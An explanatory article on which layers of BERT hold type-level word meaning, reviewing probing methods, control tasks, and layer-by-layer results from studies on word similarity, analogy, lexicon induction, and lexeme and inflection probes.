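# Where BERT Keeps Word Meaning: Evidence from Its Layers

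## What are BERT's layers, and what does it mean to find a word's meaning in one?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It takes in a passage and produces a list of numbers (a vector) for every word or word fragment, rather than writing text as later chatbots do. Other programs can use these vectors to classify the passage, pick out names or find the answer to a question. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks in *BERT*, and the model soon became a standard subject for research on what such models encode about language. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky surveyed more than 150 studies of it in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020).

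BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network made of a stack of processing steps called layers. All the layers have the same design, but each has its own weights, which are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. The version that most studies use, BERT Base, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. Because every layer outputs a new vector for every word fragment, researchers can ask at which layer a given kind of information, such as the meaning of a word, appears.

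### One sentence on its way through the model

Before BERT processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues give the vocabulary's size as 30,000; the lowercase English model that Google released has about 30,500 entries. Each entry, called a subword, is either a whole word or a fragment, and two hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with what remains until the word is finished. In the sentence "They will finalize the plan", every word has its own entry except "finalize", which becomes "final" and "##ize" and is therefore called a split word.

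BERT's tokenizer sometimes splits words where a linguist would not. In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) list several verbs ending in "-ize". The tokenizer's vocabulary includes "stabilize" and "realize" as whole words, and "tribalize" splits cleanly into "tribal" and "##ize". But "mobilize" is split into "mob", "##ili", "##ze", and "templatize" into "te", "##mp", "##lat", "##ize".

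The example sentence is now a sequence of nine subwords, counting the full stop and the special markers that the tokenizer puts at the start and end. The embedding layer, or layer 0, turns each subword into a vector. It uses a table with one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. BERT looks up the subword's row and adds two more vectors, one for the subword's position and one for the input passage it belongs to (first or second). The vector for "final" does not yet depend on its neighbor "##ize". Apart from position, it is the same vector that "final" would get in "the final score". With 30,500 rows, the table accounts for about 23 million of the model's weights, roughly a fifth.

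The subword vectors then pass through the 12 layers, each of which has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, subwords exchange information. BERT Base has 12 parallel units called heads in this step. For each subword, every head compares that subword with all the subwords in the sequence, converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and takes an average of the transformed vectors weighted by those shares. "final" and "##ize" can affect each other only in this step. The feed-forward step then works on each subword's vector separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes them through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. These sizes imply about 7 million weights per layer, two thirds of them in the feed-forward step.

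Neither step discards the vector that came in. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the attention step as

x̃ᵢ = LN(ATTN(xᵢ, X) + xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the incoming vector of one subword, X stands for the incoming vectors of the whole sequence, and ATTN is the output of the heads. LN is layer normalization, which brings the numbers to a standard spread and then applies a learned rescaling. The feed-forward step also adds its output to its input and normalizes the sum. The result is the subword's hidden state at that layer, which becomes the next layer's input.

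To measure how much of a vector comes from the surrounding text at each step, Kobayashi and colleagues split the output of the attention step into a part from the other subwords and a part from the subword itself, then compared the lengths of the two. In BERT Base, on Wikipedia text, the context contributed 18.8% on average, ranging from 1.3% to 61.3% in individual cases. Looking only at the attention shares, and ignoring the addition of xᵢ, would have put the average at 97.1%. The measurement leaves out the feed-forward step, and modest shares accumulate over 12 layers, but the result fits the idea of a running vector that each layer amends. Newer language models keep this scheme. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layer's output as its input plus one update from attention and one from the feed-forward step.

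Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the subwords at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the model guess the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage follows another. These two tasks shaped every weight in the table and the layers, so anything BERT encodes about word meaning is a by-product of them.

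### What counts as a word's meaning

The type-level meaning of a word is what it means in general, independent of any single sentence. A dictionary entry for "realize", which covers both becoming aware of something and achieving it, describes type-level meaning. Meaning in context is what the word means in a particular sentence, such as becoming aware in "she realized her mistake" or making money in "he realized a profit". Older methods such as fastText assigned each word a single vector for all its uses, so the vector could express only type-level meaning. BERT produces a new hidden state at every layer for each occurrence of a word, or at least two per layer if the word is split into subwords. It therefore has no single vector for "finalize" to look up. Researchers have to build one by combining the hidden states of its subwords, and often by averaging over many sentences, so the result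 depends partly on their method.

A lexeme is the dictionary word behind several forms, such as "walk" behind "walks" and "walked". Inflection produces those grammatical forms, while derivation produces new words, as when "final" gives "finalize". A complex word is any word with smaller meaningful parts. Inflection and derivation can be hard to tell apart. For example, "building" is a form of a verb in "she is building a house" but a noun in "a tall building". Hofmann and colleagues tried to keep inflected forms out of their data by dropping endings such as "-ing", but acknowledged that no clean separation exists.

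Whether a word is complex (built from smaller meaningful parts) is separate from whether BERT's tokenizer splits it. "Stabilize" is complex, but it is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary. The tokenizer may split a rare surname into four meaningless fragments.

### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

To find out whether a layer encodes some property, researchers usually train a small separate classifier called a probe. They run many sentences through BERT, keep the hidden states from one layer, and label each with the property, such as the word's part of speech. They train the probe to predict the label on some of these hidden states and test it on the rest, leaving BERT's own weights unchanged. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the hidden state's 768 numbers for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. More elaborate probes are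 small neural networks.

A high score does not by itself show that the layer encodes parts of speech. The score also depends on the probe and the labeled data, and a probe can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A particular risk is that the probe memorizes words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb", and do the same for thousands of other words, without relying on any information about grammar. It can do this if each vector reveals which word it belongs to and the test sentences repeat words from the training sentences.

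Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing each word and recalling its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a slightly older model with two context-sensitive layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network had enough capacity to learn almost any labeling of the words.

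An example with invented numbers shows how a control task can change a comparison of layers. Suppose a researcher probes layers 2 and 9 of BERT for whether a noun names a living thing, using 1,000 test occurrences. The probe gets 920 right at layer 2 and 900 at layer 9. For the control task, the researcher randomly assigns each noun a label and keeps it in every sentence, so "horse" may always be labeled "not living." After retraining on these labels, the probe gets 800 right at layer 2 and 650 at layer 9. Selectivity is 92 − 80 = 12 points at layer 2 and 90 − 65 = 25 points at layer 9. Layer 2 has slightly higher accuracy but much lower selectivity, because more of its score could come from recognizing individual nouns.

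Hewitt and Liang found such a reversal in ELMo. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that it was more accurate at the first layer because word identity is easier to pick up nearer the input.

Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model for the label, which reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech. Taken at face value, this result made it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The conflict casts doubt on the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. Control accuracy also depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word.

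This matters a good deal for type-level meaning, which is tied to word identity. A layer whose vectors make each word easy to recognize will score well on the control task, and so show low selectivity, even if it also places words of similar meaning close together. A cleaner test uses words left out of the probe's training data. Memorized labels don't help with those words, so accuracy on the control task drops to chance.

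A probe's score also needs a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is what simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. Garg rechecked four well-known probing claims about large language models against a floor computed from the input text. Some held up, but the text alone largely accounted for others. In the invented example, 92% at layer 2 would be much less impressive if a probe on the embedding layer had already reached 90%.

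### Readable, used and stored

If a probe succeeds at layer 4, with good controls and on words it hasn't seen, then the property can be read from that layer's output. People often make two stronger claims as well, that the model uses the information at that point and that the weights of layer 4 store it.

A probe may find information in a hidden state that BERT does not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, note that a hidden state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. They accept probes as a way to show that information is present and to compare layers, but not as evidence that a model relies on it. To show that BERT uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by erasing it from the hidden states and checking whether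 BERT's guesses get worse.

BERT's hidden states exist only while it processes a particular text, but its weights remain afterward, so anything it retains about "finalize" from its training must be stored in the weights. To locate that information, researchers alter components of the model and see which changes affect the behavior in question. Barez and colleagues describe research that used this method to trace factual associations to feed-forward weights, but they warn that a model may hold the same information in several places and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

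Because BERT's design is additive, each layer passes on most of what it received, and information that a probe finds at layer 4 may have entered at layer 0. In the example sentence, the hidden state of "final" at layer 4 will probably still contain information about endings. The word's row in the embedding table could have supplied all of it, so finding it there is not enough reason to think that layers 1 to 4 store anything about the word. The same is true of "stabilize", which also has its own row. "Finalize" is more interesting because it has no row, so some layer has to combine its two parts. It is an open question whether that layer retrieves a stored meaning or computes one from the parts.

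*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to separate what a layer adds from what the embedding layer, layer 0, already provided. The method trains one probe on the layer 0 vector alone and another on that vector joined to the hidden state from a higher layer, then subtracts the first result from the second. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT with the same layer design, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The subtraction showed that only the portion already available at layer 0 fades, while the portion that depends on context persists into much deeper layers. An ordinary curve of probe scores by layer therefore combines information supplied by the input with information computed by the layers.

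### Where the claim about the lower layers comes from

Published work often doesn't distinguish between what can be read from BERT's hidden states and what is stored in its weights. For example, Rogers and colleagues introduce their review of BERT's abilities as a survey of knowledge encoded in its weights, then list probes of its hidden states among the usual ways to study that knowledge.

Hofmann and colleagues rely on earlier research for their claim that BERT keeps the meanings of frequent complex words in its lower layers. They argue that BERT can either recall a complex word's meaning whole or compute it from the subwords. "Finalize" and "mobilize" have no vocabulary entry, but they occur 2,540 and 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, which Hofmann and colleagues reason is often enough for BERT to store their meanings in its weights during training. A footnote cites *Probing Pretrained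 Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, by Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), for the claim that such knowledge "is stored in the lower layers of BERT". Hofmann and colleagues' own experiments compare ways of splitting words, not layers.

In that study, Vulić and colleagues took hidden states from different layers, turned them into one vector per word, and measured how well those vectors did on tasks such as judging similarity of meaning. They did not examine weights directly. Their vocabulary was the 100,000 most frequent words in each language, and they did not treat split or complex words as a separate group. The footnote therefore goes further than its source in two ways. It treats what researchers can read in a layer's output as what the layer stores, and it applies a result about frequent words in general to complex words that BERT has to split. The first step has some basis in the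 source, since Vulić and colleagues also write of knowledge "stored" in the model's parameters. But they state their finding more cautiously than the footnote does, saying that lower layers carry more type-level knowledge but that this knowledge is spread across several layers.

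## Which layers give the best vectors for words out of context?

In the study that Hofmann and colleagues cite, Vulić and colleagues tested BERT's word vectors in six languages: English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. For each language, they used a BERT Base model trained on that language alone. They evaluated its vectors with five standard tests for older word vectors such as fastText's.

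### From hidden states to one vector per word

In isolated encoding, the researcher feeds BERT a single word with only the special markers at the start and end. In context-averaged encoding, the researcher runs many sentences containing the word through BERT and averages the word's hidden states. Vulić and colleagues averaged over 10 or 100 sentences per word, drawn from a sample of one million sentences per language. The English, German and Finnish samples came from debates in the European Parliament. If a word never occurred in the sample, they used its isolated encoding.

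For a split word, they averaged the vectors of its subwords. At layer 0, "finalize" is roughly the midpoint between the table's rows for "final" and "##ize". Layer 0 doesn't depend on neighboring words, so both procedures give nearly the same vector there, differing only in the position information. From layer 1 upward, the two vectors can differ more.

The researcher must also pick a layer or average over several. Vulić and colleagues tried single layers and averages over all layers from layer 0 up to a chosen layer.

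### The five tests

The similarity test uses 1,888 word pairs that people rated for closeness in meaning, in English, Finnish, Chinese and Russian. For each pair, the researcher computes the cosine between the two vectors, which is high when they point in similar directions. The score is Spearman's correlation between the cosines and the human ratings. It is 1 if the pairs are in the same order on both measures and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

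The analogy test has 99,200 English questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The method computes c − a + b and picks the word whose vector is nearest to the result in the 100,000-word vocabulary. The score is the proportion of correct answers. Some questions test word forms rather than meanings.

Bilingual lexicon induction tests whether vectors from two separately trained models can be matched. A program uses 5,000 known translation pairs to learn a mapping from one language's vectors to the other's, then looks for the translations of 2,000 other words. Each word adds 1 to the score if its correct translation ranks first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. The study covers ten language pairs.

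Cross-lingual retrieval uses the same mapped vectors to match 60 queries in one language with documents in another. Each query and document is represented as a weighted sum of its word vectors. In relation prediction, a neural network takes two word vectors and classifies the words as synonyms, opposites, a kind and its category, a part and its whole, or unrelated. This is the only one of the five tests that requires training a neural network on the vectors.

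### Scores layer by layer

Vulić and colleagues reported single-layer scores for every task except relation prediction. The table shows five of their nine rows, all for context-averaged encoding with 100 sentences. The last two lines show the scores at layers 0 and 12 divided by the best score in each column.

| Layer | English similarity | Finnish similarity | English analogy | English–German lexicon | German–Finnish lexicon |
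|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .503 | .445 | .220 | .310 | .211 |
| 1 | **.513** | **.466** | .272 | .354 | .245 |
| 2 | .505 | .445 | **.293** | .379 | .268 |
| 3 | .510 | .436 | .285 | **.400** | .283 |
| 4 | .505 | .430 | **.293** | .394 | .289 |
| 5 | .484 | .434 | .261 | .393 | **.303** |
| 6 | .459 | .421 | .240 | .373 | .291 |
| 7 | .435 | .404 | .217 | .358 | .292 |
| 8 | .402 | .374 | .199 | .311 | .288 |
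| 9 | .361 | .346 | .171 | .272 | .282 |
| 10 | .362 | .333 | .189 | .273 | .262 |
| 11 | .372 | .324 | .221 | .264 | .219 |
| 12 | .390 | .286 | .229 | .287 | .236 |
| Layer 0 ÷ peak | 98% | 95% | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Layer 12 ÷ peak | 76% | 61% | 78% | 72% | 78% |

Every peak lies between layers 1 and 5, including those in the four rows left out here, but the decline above the peak varies widely. In German–Finnish lexicon induction, layer 9 still reaches 93% of the best score. In that column and in analogy, the top layer beats layer 0. The retrieval scores are so low that they are weak evidence either way. The best single layer for English–German retrieval scores .060, compared with .193 for fastText.

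For English similarity, the 12 layers add almost nothing to what the input table provides. Lexicon induction and analogy gain much more from the first few layers. One possible reason is that these two tests search the whole vocabulary of 100,000 words. The English model has only about 30,500 entries, so it must split at least two thirds of those words, and at layer 0 a split word's vector is just the average of its fragments' vectors. Confirming this explanation would require separate scores for split words, which the results don't include.

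### What "most" can mean

The percentages in the table are ratios of scores, not shares of information. Layers 0 and 12 reach 98% and 76% of the English similarity peak, and these add up to far more than 100% because the two layers largely repeat the same information. The ratios also depend on the scale of the scores. Statisticians often square a correlation to express how much of the variation in one ranking the other accounts for. Squaring these scores lowers layer 12's ratio from 76% to 58%, although the vectors haven't changed.

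The rise from .310 at layer 0 to .400 at layer 3 means that information about meaning has become easier to use. The vectors of words with related meanings have moved to positions where a cosine or a simple mapping can detect the relation. The higher layers can't add information about the input, in the information-theoretic sense, because BERT computes each layer entirely from the one below. Layer 0 already identifies the word, and that determines its general meaning.

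The table supports the claim that "most type-level meaning is in the lower layers" in two senses. Lower layers reach the best single-layer scores, and simple comparisons of vectors work better there. The table does not show that more than half of BERT's knowledge of words sits in the lower layers and is missing from the upper ones.

### Averages over several layers

No single layer matches the best average over several layers. In English–German lexicon induction, the average of layers 0 to 2 scores .401, which is higher than any of those layers alone and level with layer 3, the best single layer. The average of all 13 layers (0 to 12) scores .542. Across all ten language pairs, the score rises from .308 for layers 0 to 2 to .356 for layers 0 to 4 and .406 for layers 0 to 8, then stays almost level (.410 for layers 0 to 10, .407 for all). Averaging barely helps on English similarity, where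 the best score with any setting is .518, compared with .513 for layer 1 alone, and the score drops slightly when the average extends past layer 4.

The lexicon results fit Vulić and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge about words is spread over several layers, since layers 5 to 8 seem to contribute something useful. But part of the gain from averaging may have another explanation. The layers have much in common, so averaging them strengthens what they share and cancels some of what is peculiar to each. An average could therefore outperform each layer on its own even if all the layers contained the same knowledge about words.

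Later work on word senses also combined layers. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022) tested 14 variants of BERT and similar models, building sense vectors from all the layers of each and weighting the layers based on a probing analysis. They found this combination crucial for getting good sense vectors from the newer models.

### The contrast between the bottom and top halves

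Vulić and colleagues also report a much sharper contrast. Averaging the lower layers gives .561 for similarity and .432 for lexicon induction, while averaging the upper layers gives only .218 and .230. These figures are averages over languages, so .561 is not an English score, and it is higher than any English score in the study. The two groups also overlap at layer 6. According to the study's appendix, the lower group covers layers 0 to 6 and the upper group covers layers 6 to 12.

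Part of the gap between the lower and upper halves of BERT's layers arises because the upper layers give poor vectors for words encoded without a sentence. In English–German lexicon induction, layer 12 scores .104 when words are encoded alone and .287 when their vectors are averaged over 100 sentences. The average of layers 0 to 2 scores nearly the same both ways, at .390 and .401.

The same language pair gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With isolated encoding, the lower group scores .461 and the upper group .230, a ratio of 2.0. The study has no matching group scores for context-averaged words, but the table's single-layer scores average .372 over layers 0 to 6 and .305 over layers 6 to 12, a ratio of 1.2. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the first uses scores of averaged vectors and the second uses averages of single-layer scores. Still, the lower layers'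 advantage looks much smaller when BERT encodes words in real sentences.

A likely reason is that BERT rarely, if ever, saw a lone word during training. Without a sentence around it, a word's subwords can exchange information only with each other and with the special markers, which seem to be a poor source of information. When Vulić and colleagues included the markers' vectors in a word's average, the English–German score for all layers fell from .446 to .313.

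Isolated encoding helps show what the model itself stores, because it uses no sample sentences. In context-averaged encoding, some of the information in a word's vector may come from those sentences. With isolated encoding, the average of layers 0 to 2 reaches .390 in English–German lexicon induction, well above the .310 of layer 0, whose vectors hardly depend on the encoding. The improvement must come from the weights of layers 1 and 2. This is some evidence that these layers store knowledge useful for word meaning, but the study has no comparison with untrained layers, which would show how much of the gain comes from training.

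Relation prediction doesn't show the contrast in English. With isolated encoding, the lower group scores .699 and the upper group .704, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In German the lower group leads, .677 to .658. Layer 12 alone scores .683 in English, above fastText's .660. The neural network can evidently find relations between words in the upper layers that a plain cosine misses. However, even random vectors score .473 in English, while guessing among five equally common answers would give about .200. A random vector contains no information except which word it belongs to, so the network probably reaches .473 by memorizing individual words, as probes can.

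### Comparing the layers' word maps directly

The tests so far measure how useful a layer's vectors are. To compare two sets of vectors with each other, Vulić and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether both sets arrange the same words in the same way:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables with one row per word and 768 columns, after scaling every vector to the same length and subtracting the average vector. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula is equivalent to building a word-by-word similarity table for each set and taking the cosine between the two. The result is 1 if one similarity table is a constant multiple of the other. Rotating all the vectors together, or stretching them by the same amount, doesn't change the result.

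Suppose, for illustration, that each layer gives one number per word. One layer gives "horse" 1, "pony" 1 and "tax" −2, and another gives them −2, −2 and 4. Both layers put the two animals together and "tax" far away, so CKA is 12² / (6 × 24) = 1 even though the numbers differ. If the second layer instead gives "horse" 1, "pony" −2 and "tax" 1, it groups "horse" with "tax", and CKA falls to 3² / (6 × 6) = 0.25.

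Vulić and colleagues found that neighboring layers of the same model arrange words more similarly than distant layers do, and that the pattern is almost the same in English and Finnish. Layers with similar arrangements can still differ in quality. Between layers 5 and 8, the English word-similarity score drops from .484 to .402 and the English–German lexicon score drops from .393 to .311.

They also compared models of different languages, using 7,000 translation pairs and matching each English word with its translation. True translations gave much higher CKA than random pairs, so models trained separately on different languages arrange corresponding words in partly similar ways. The match was closest in the middle of the model, at layers 5 to 8, somewhat above the single layers that score best in lexicon induction. For averages of layers, the rank correlation between CKA and lexicon induction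 scores was 1.0 for English–Finnish, .99 for German–Finnish and .83 for English–German.

### How BERT's vectors compare with fastText

With the best settings, BERT's vectors beat fastText's on similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese, on analogy, and on relation prediction (.722 to .660 in English). FastText did better on average in the two cross-lingual tasks, scoring .448 against .410 in lexicon induction and .148 against .110 in retrieval. Vulić and colleagues caution that the models were trained on different texts, and they do not explain why the results differ between tasks.

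More recent work supports BERT's lead on similarity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested several older kinds of word vectors on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs rated for similarity. BERT had the highest correlation of these, .581, ahead of fastText, while vectors from a newer language model reached .705. However, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that context-free vectors from large language models sometimes capture similarity less well than older models do.

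Vulić and colleagues asked whether vectors extracted from models like BERT would make the older kind obsolete. As of November 2026, they had not. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* that fixed word vectors are still used where a model has to be small and fast, and that developers now also derive them from models like BERT.

### Other ways of extracting the vectors

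Two other studies from 2020 show that the best layer depends on how researchers combine a word's hidden states into one vector. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared encoding each word alone with averaging its vectors across Wikipedia sentences, using four English sets of rated word pairs. Averaging across sentences worked much better. For words split into subwords, taking the mean of the subword vectors worked better than using only the last one or taking the highest or lowest values. With 100,000 sentences for about 2,000 words, layers 0 to 3 of BERT Base performed best, and performance dropped sharply in later layers.

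The best layer tended to move up as Bommasani and colleagues added sentences. On SimLex-999 it went from layer 1 with 10,000 sentences to layer 3 with a million, and on a set of 3,500 verb pairs it went from layer 1 to layer 4. The shift was larger in BERT Large, which has 24 layers, where the best layer on SimLex-999 went from 1 with 100,000 sentences to 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that hidden states vary more from sentence to sentence in later layers, so a reliable average requires more sentences. For BERT Base, the best layers stayed in the lower third even with a million sentences, about 500 per word, which agrees with the results of Vulić and colleagues.

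*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) summarized each word by the first principal component of its hidden states, the main direction in which they vary, instead of their average. In BERT's lower layers, this vector beat fastText on many benchmarks. But on average, a single vector could explain no more than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states in any layer.

Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, gave each word several vectors. They collected up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, grouped the word's hidden states at each layer into clusters of similar uses, and averaged each cluster into one vector. To compare two words, they took the highest cosine between any vector of one and any vector of the other. "Bishop" can then match "rook" through its chess uses and "rabbi" through its religious ones.

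With this method, the peak moved to the upper half of the model. Counting BERT's layers from 1 to 12, the correlation on SimLex-999 was highest at layer 9, where it reached .608 with five clusters per word. The best single vectors that Bommasani and colleagues got from BERT Base reached .513. The correlation for verb pairs peaked at layer 8. Chronis and Erk argue that plain averages work best in early layers because averaging destroys the distinctions between uses found in later layers. Xue and colleagues found a similar loss in simpler word vectors. Giving the verb "run" and the noun "run" separate vectors improved results on verb similarity, but averaging the two afterwards removed most or all of the gain.

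This result weakens the claim that the lower layers hold type-level meaning, but doesn't refute it. Choosing the closest pair of clusters lets each word act as context for the other, so the method no longer compares two general meanings. Chronis and Erk accept this and argue that people also use each word as context for the other when they judge whether two words are similar.

They also separated similarity from relatedness. "Rug" and "carpet" are similar, while "car" and "gasoline" are related without being similar. The top layer did best on all the relatedness sets. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) found a compatible pattern for words in sentences. Up to layer 8, BERT got better at ranking synonyms first, and after that it tended to get worse. Some of the decline in the table above may therefore reflect a change in which words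 the upper layers place together, since a layer that puts "car" close to "gasoline" scores lower on the similarity test.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

*Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three ways of encoding a word in ten language models: in isolation, averaged over contexts, and within the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" It uses linear probes for properties that psychologists study in words, rather than the tests used in 2020. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a simple prompt to a lone word improves similarity scores in models designed to produce one vector per text. This is consistent with the poor results for isolated words in BERT's upper layers, though BERT is a different kind of model.

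*From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares word vectors layer by layer under four kinds of context, but leaves out layer 0 on the grounds that it mostly reflects the word's identity. That is reasonable for a study of how context shapes similarity, but layer 0 is the most important baseline for type-level meaning. These newer studies use different measures or models, so they don't confirm or correct the layer-by-layer scores from 2020.

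## Which layers reveal a word's identity and its inflection?

Vulić and colleagues compared the vectors of different words with one another. With probes, researchers can answer the more basic question of whether a single hidden state still shows which word it came from and in which grammatical form. For example, a probe for the lexeme has to give "walk" and "walked" the same label, while a probe for inflection has to group "walked" with "jumped".

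In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025, revised 2026), Li and Subramani trained both kinds of probe at every layer of 25 models, from BERT Base to language models with about 8 billion weights. The study covers English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, but BERT Base and BERT Large appear only among the 19 models for English.

The English data consist of 54,816 word occurrences from a corpus with grammatical labels, covering 7,848 lexemes in 11,720 forms. The eight inflection labels include singular, plural, past and superlative. Li and Subramani ran whole sentences through each model and took the hidden state of the target word, using only the last subword if the tokenizer had split it. BERT's tokenizer splits about 7% of these words, so the results mainly describe words with their own row in the embedding table, such as "stabilize", rather than words that it splits, such as "finalize".

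At each layer they trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 64 hidden units. The linear probe's weights come from ridge regression:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is one hidden state. Y has one column per label, and each row has a 1 in the correct label's column and 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 0.01, keeps the weights from growing too large. Multiplying a new hidden state by W gives the weighted sums that determine the probe's predicted label.

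### BERT's scores at five depths

The table shows the linear probe's results. The 0% point is presumably the embedding layer, so the five depths would be layers 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in BERT Base. The control rows show accuracy with random labels, calculated here by subtracting selectivity from accuracy.

| Linear probe, English | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, lexeme accuracy | .858 | .773 | .665 | .564 | .507 |
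| BERT Base, lexeme control | .764 | .641 | .531 | .450 | .406 |
| BERT Base, lexeme selectivity | .094 | .132 | .134 | .114 | .101 |
| BERT Base, inflection accuracy | .934 | .971 | .977 | .966 | .951 |
| BERT Base, inflection control | .586 | .485 | .421 | .370 | .342 |
| BERT Base, inflection selectivity | .348 | .486 | .556 | .596 | .609 |
| BERT Large, lexeme accuracy | .896 | .820 | .737 | .585 | .531 |
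| BERT Large, lexeme selectivity | .083 | .145 | .148 | .119 | .107 |
| BERT Large, inflection accuracy | .938 | .972 | .978 | .966 | .949 |
| BERT Large, inflection selectivity | .292 | .459 | .520 | .598 | .603 |

Lexeme accuracy drops steadily with depth in both models, while inflection accuracy stays between .93 and .98, compared with .36 for always answering "singular". Across the English models, lexeme accuracy starts between about .8 and 1.0 and then falls, most steeply in encoders, which, like BERT, turn text into vectors rather than generate it. It falls from .914 to .309 in DeBERTa, a later encoder, but only from .864 to .749 in Llama 3.1 8B, which generates text.

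Part of the decline in the linear probe's accuracy on BERT reflects a change in how the vectors encode the lexeme, since the neural network probe recovers more. Its accuracy is .808 at half depth and .629 at the top. The vectors also remain spread across many directions. In BERT Base, capturing 90% of their variance takes 461 directions in the first layer and 446 in the last.

Errors are concentrated in rare words and rare forms. Averaged over BERT Base's layers, the linear probe gets 98% of plurals right but only 76% of superlatives.

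### Why random labels are almost as easy as lexemes

Across models, Li and Subramani report selectivity near zero for lexemes and between .4 and .6 for inflection. BERT Base's lexeme selectivity, at .094 to .134, isn't quite zero, but it is small compared with the accuracy. They conclude that surface correlations account for most of the early lexeme accuracy, and that the models encode inflection in a stable form that a linear probe can decode.

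Much of the difference comes from the control task, which assigns random labels to word forms rather than lexemes. In the real lexeme task, "walk" and "walked" share one label, and "jump" and "jumped" share another. In the control task, "walk" might get label 17, "walked" 402, "jump" 9 and "jumped" 3,051. A probe that recognizes each of the four forms passes both tasks. The English data have only about 1.5 forms per lexeme, so the real task contains little regularity beyond the identity of each form. The same forms must also occur in both the training and test data, since the control scores would otherwise be at chance.

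Recognizing forms helps much less with the inflection control. A linear probe has 768 weights per label, or about 6,000 for eight inflection labels and about six million for 7,848 lexemes. Six thousand weights are too few to memorize random labels for 11,720 forms, but they are enough to learn the real labels if forms with the same inflection, such as past forms, share a feature that a single weighted sum can detect. The number of labels could therefore produce a large gap in selectivity even if a layer encoded lexemes and inflection equally well. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the difficulty of the lexeme task may explain part of the gap.

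If this explanation is right, selectivity in the other languages should be lower where lexemes have fewer forms, because the real task is then more like the control. The next table compares forms per lexeme, calculated from the study's word counts, with the linear probe's lexeme selectivity halfway through the layers of the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
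|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | −.001 |
| German | 1.32 | .104 |
| English | 1.49 | .121 |
| French | 1.77 | .145 |
| Russian | 2.86 | .218 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | .003 |

Chinese words hardly inflect, so the two tasks differ only in the names of their labels. Selectivity for Chinese is therefore zero, even though the probe identifies 84% of the lexemes. The next four languages follow the expected order, but Turkish doesn't. I have no good explanation for this except that the Turkish data set is less than half the size of any other.

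BERT Base's inflection selectivity rises from .348 at the bottom to .609 at the top. Nearly all of the increase comes from the control score, which falls from .586 to .342 as individual words become harder to recognize. Inflection accuracy barely changes, so the increase is not evidence that the upper layers encode inflection more strongly.

### Identity is less than meaning

High lexeme accuracy in the lower layers shows that a probe can tell which word a vector belongs to, but not that the vector encodes the word's meaning. If the embedding table held 768 random numbers for each entry, a lexeme probe could still score well because each row would identify its word. But "horse" would be no closer to "pony" than to "tax", and the similarity test from 2020 would give a score near zero.

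In BERT Base, words become slightly harder to identify above the bottom layer, with lexeme accuracy falling from .858 there to .773 a quarter of the way up. Over the same layers, the vectors become more useful for comparing words, as measured by Vulić and colleagues' English analogy score.

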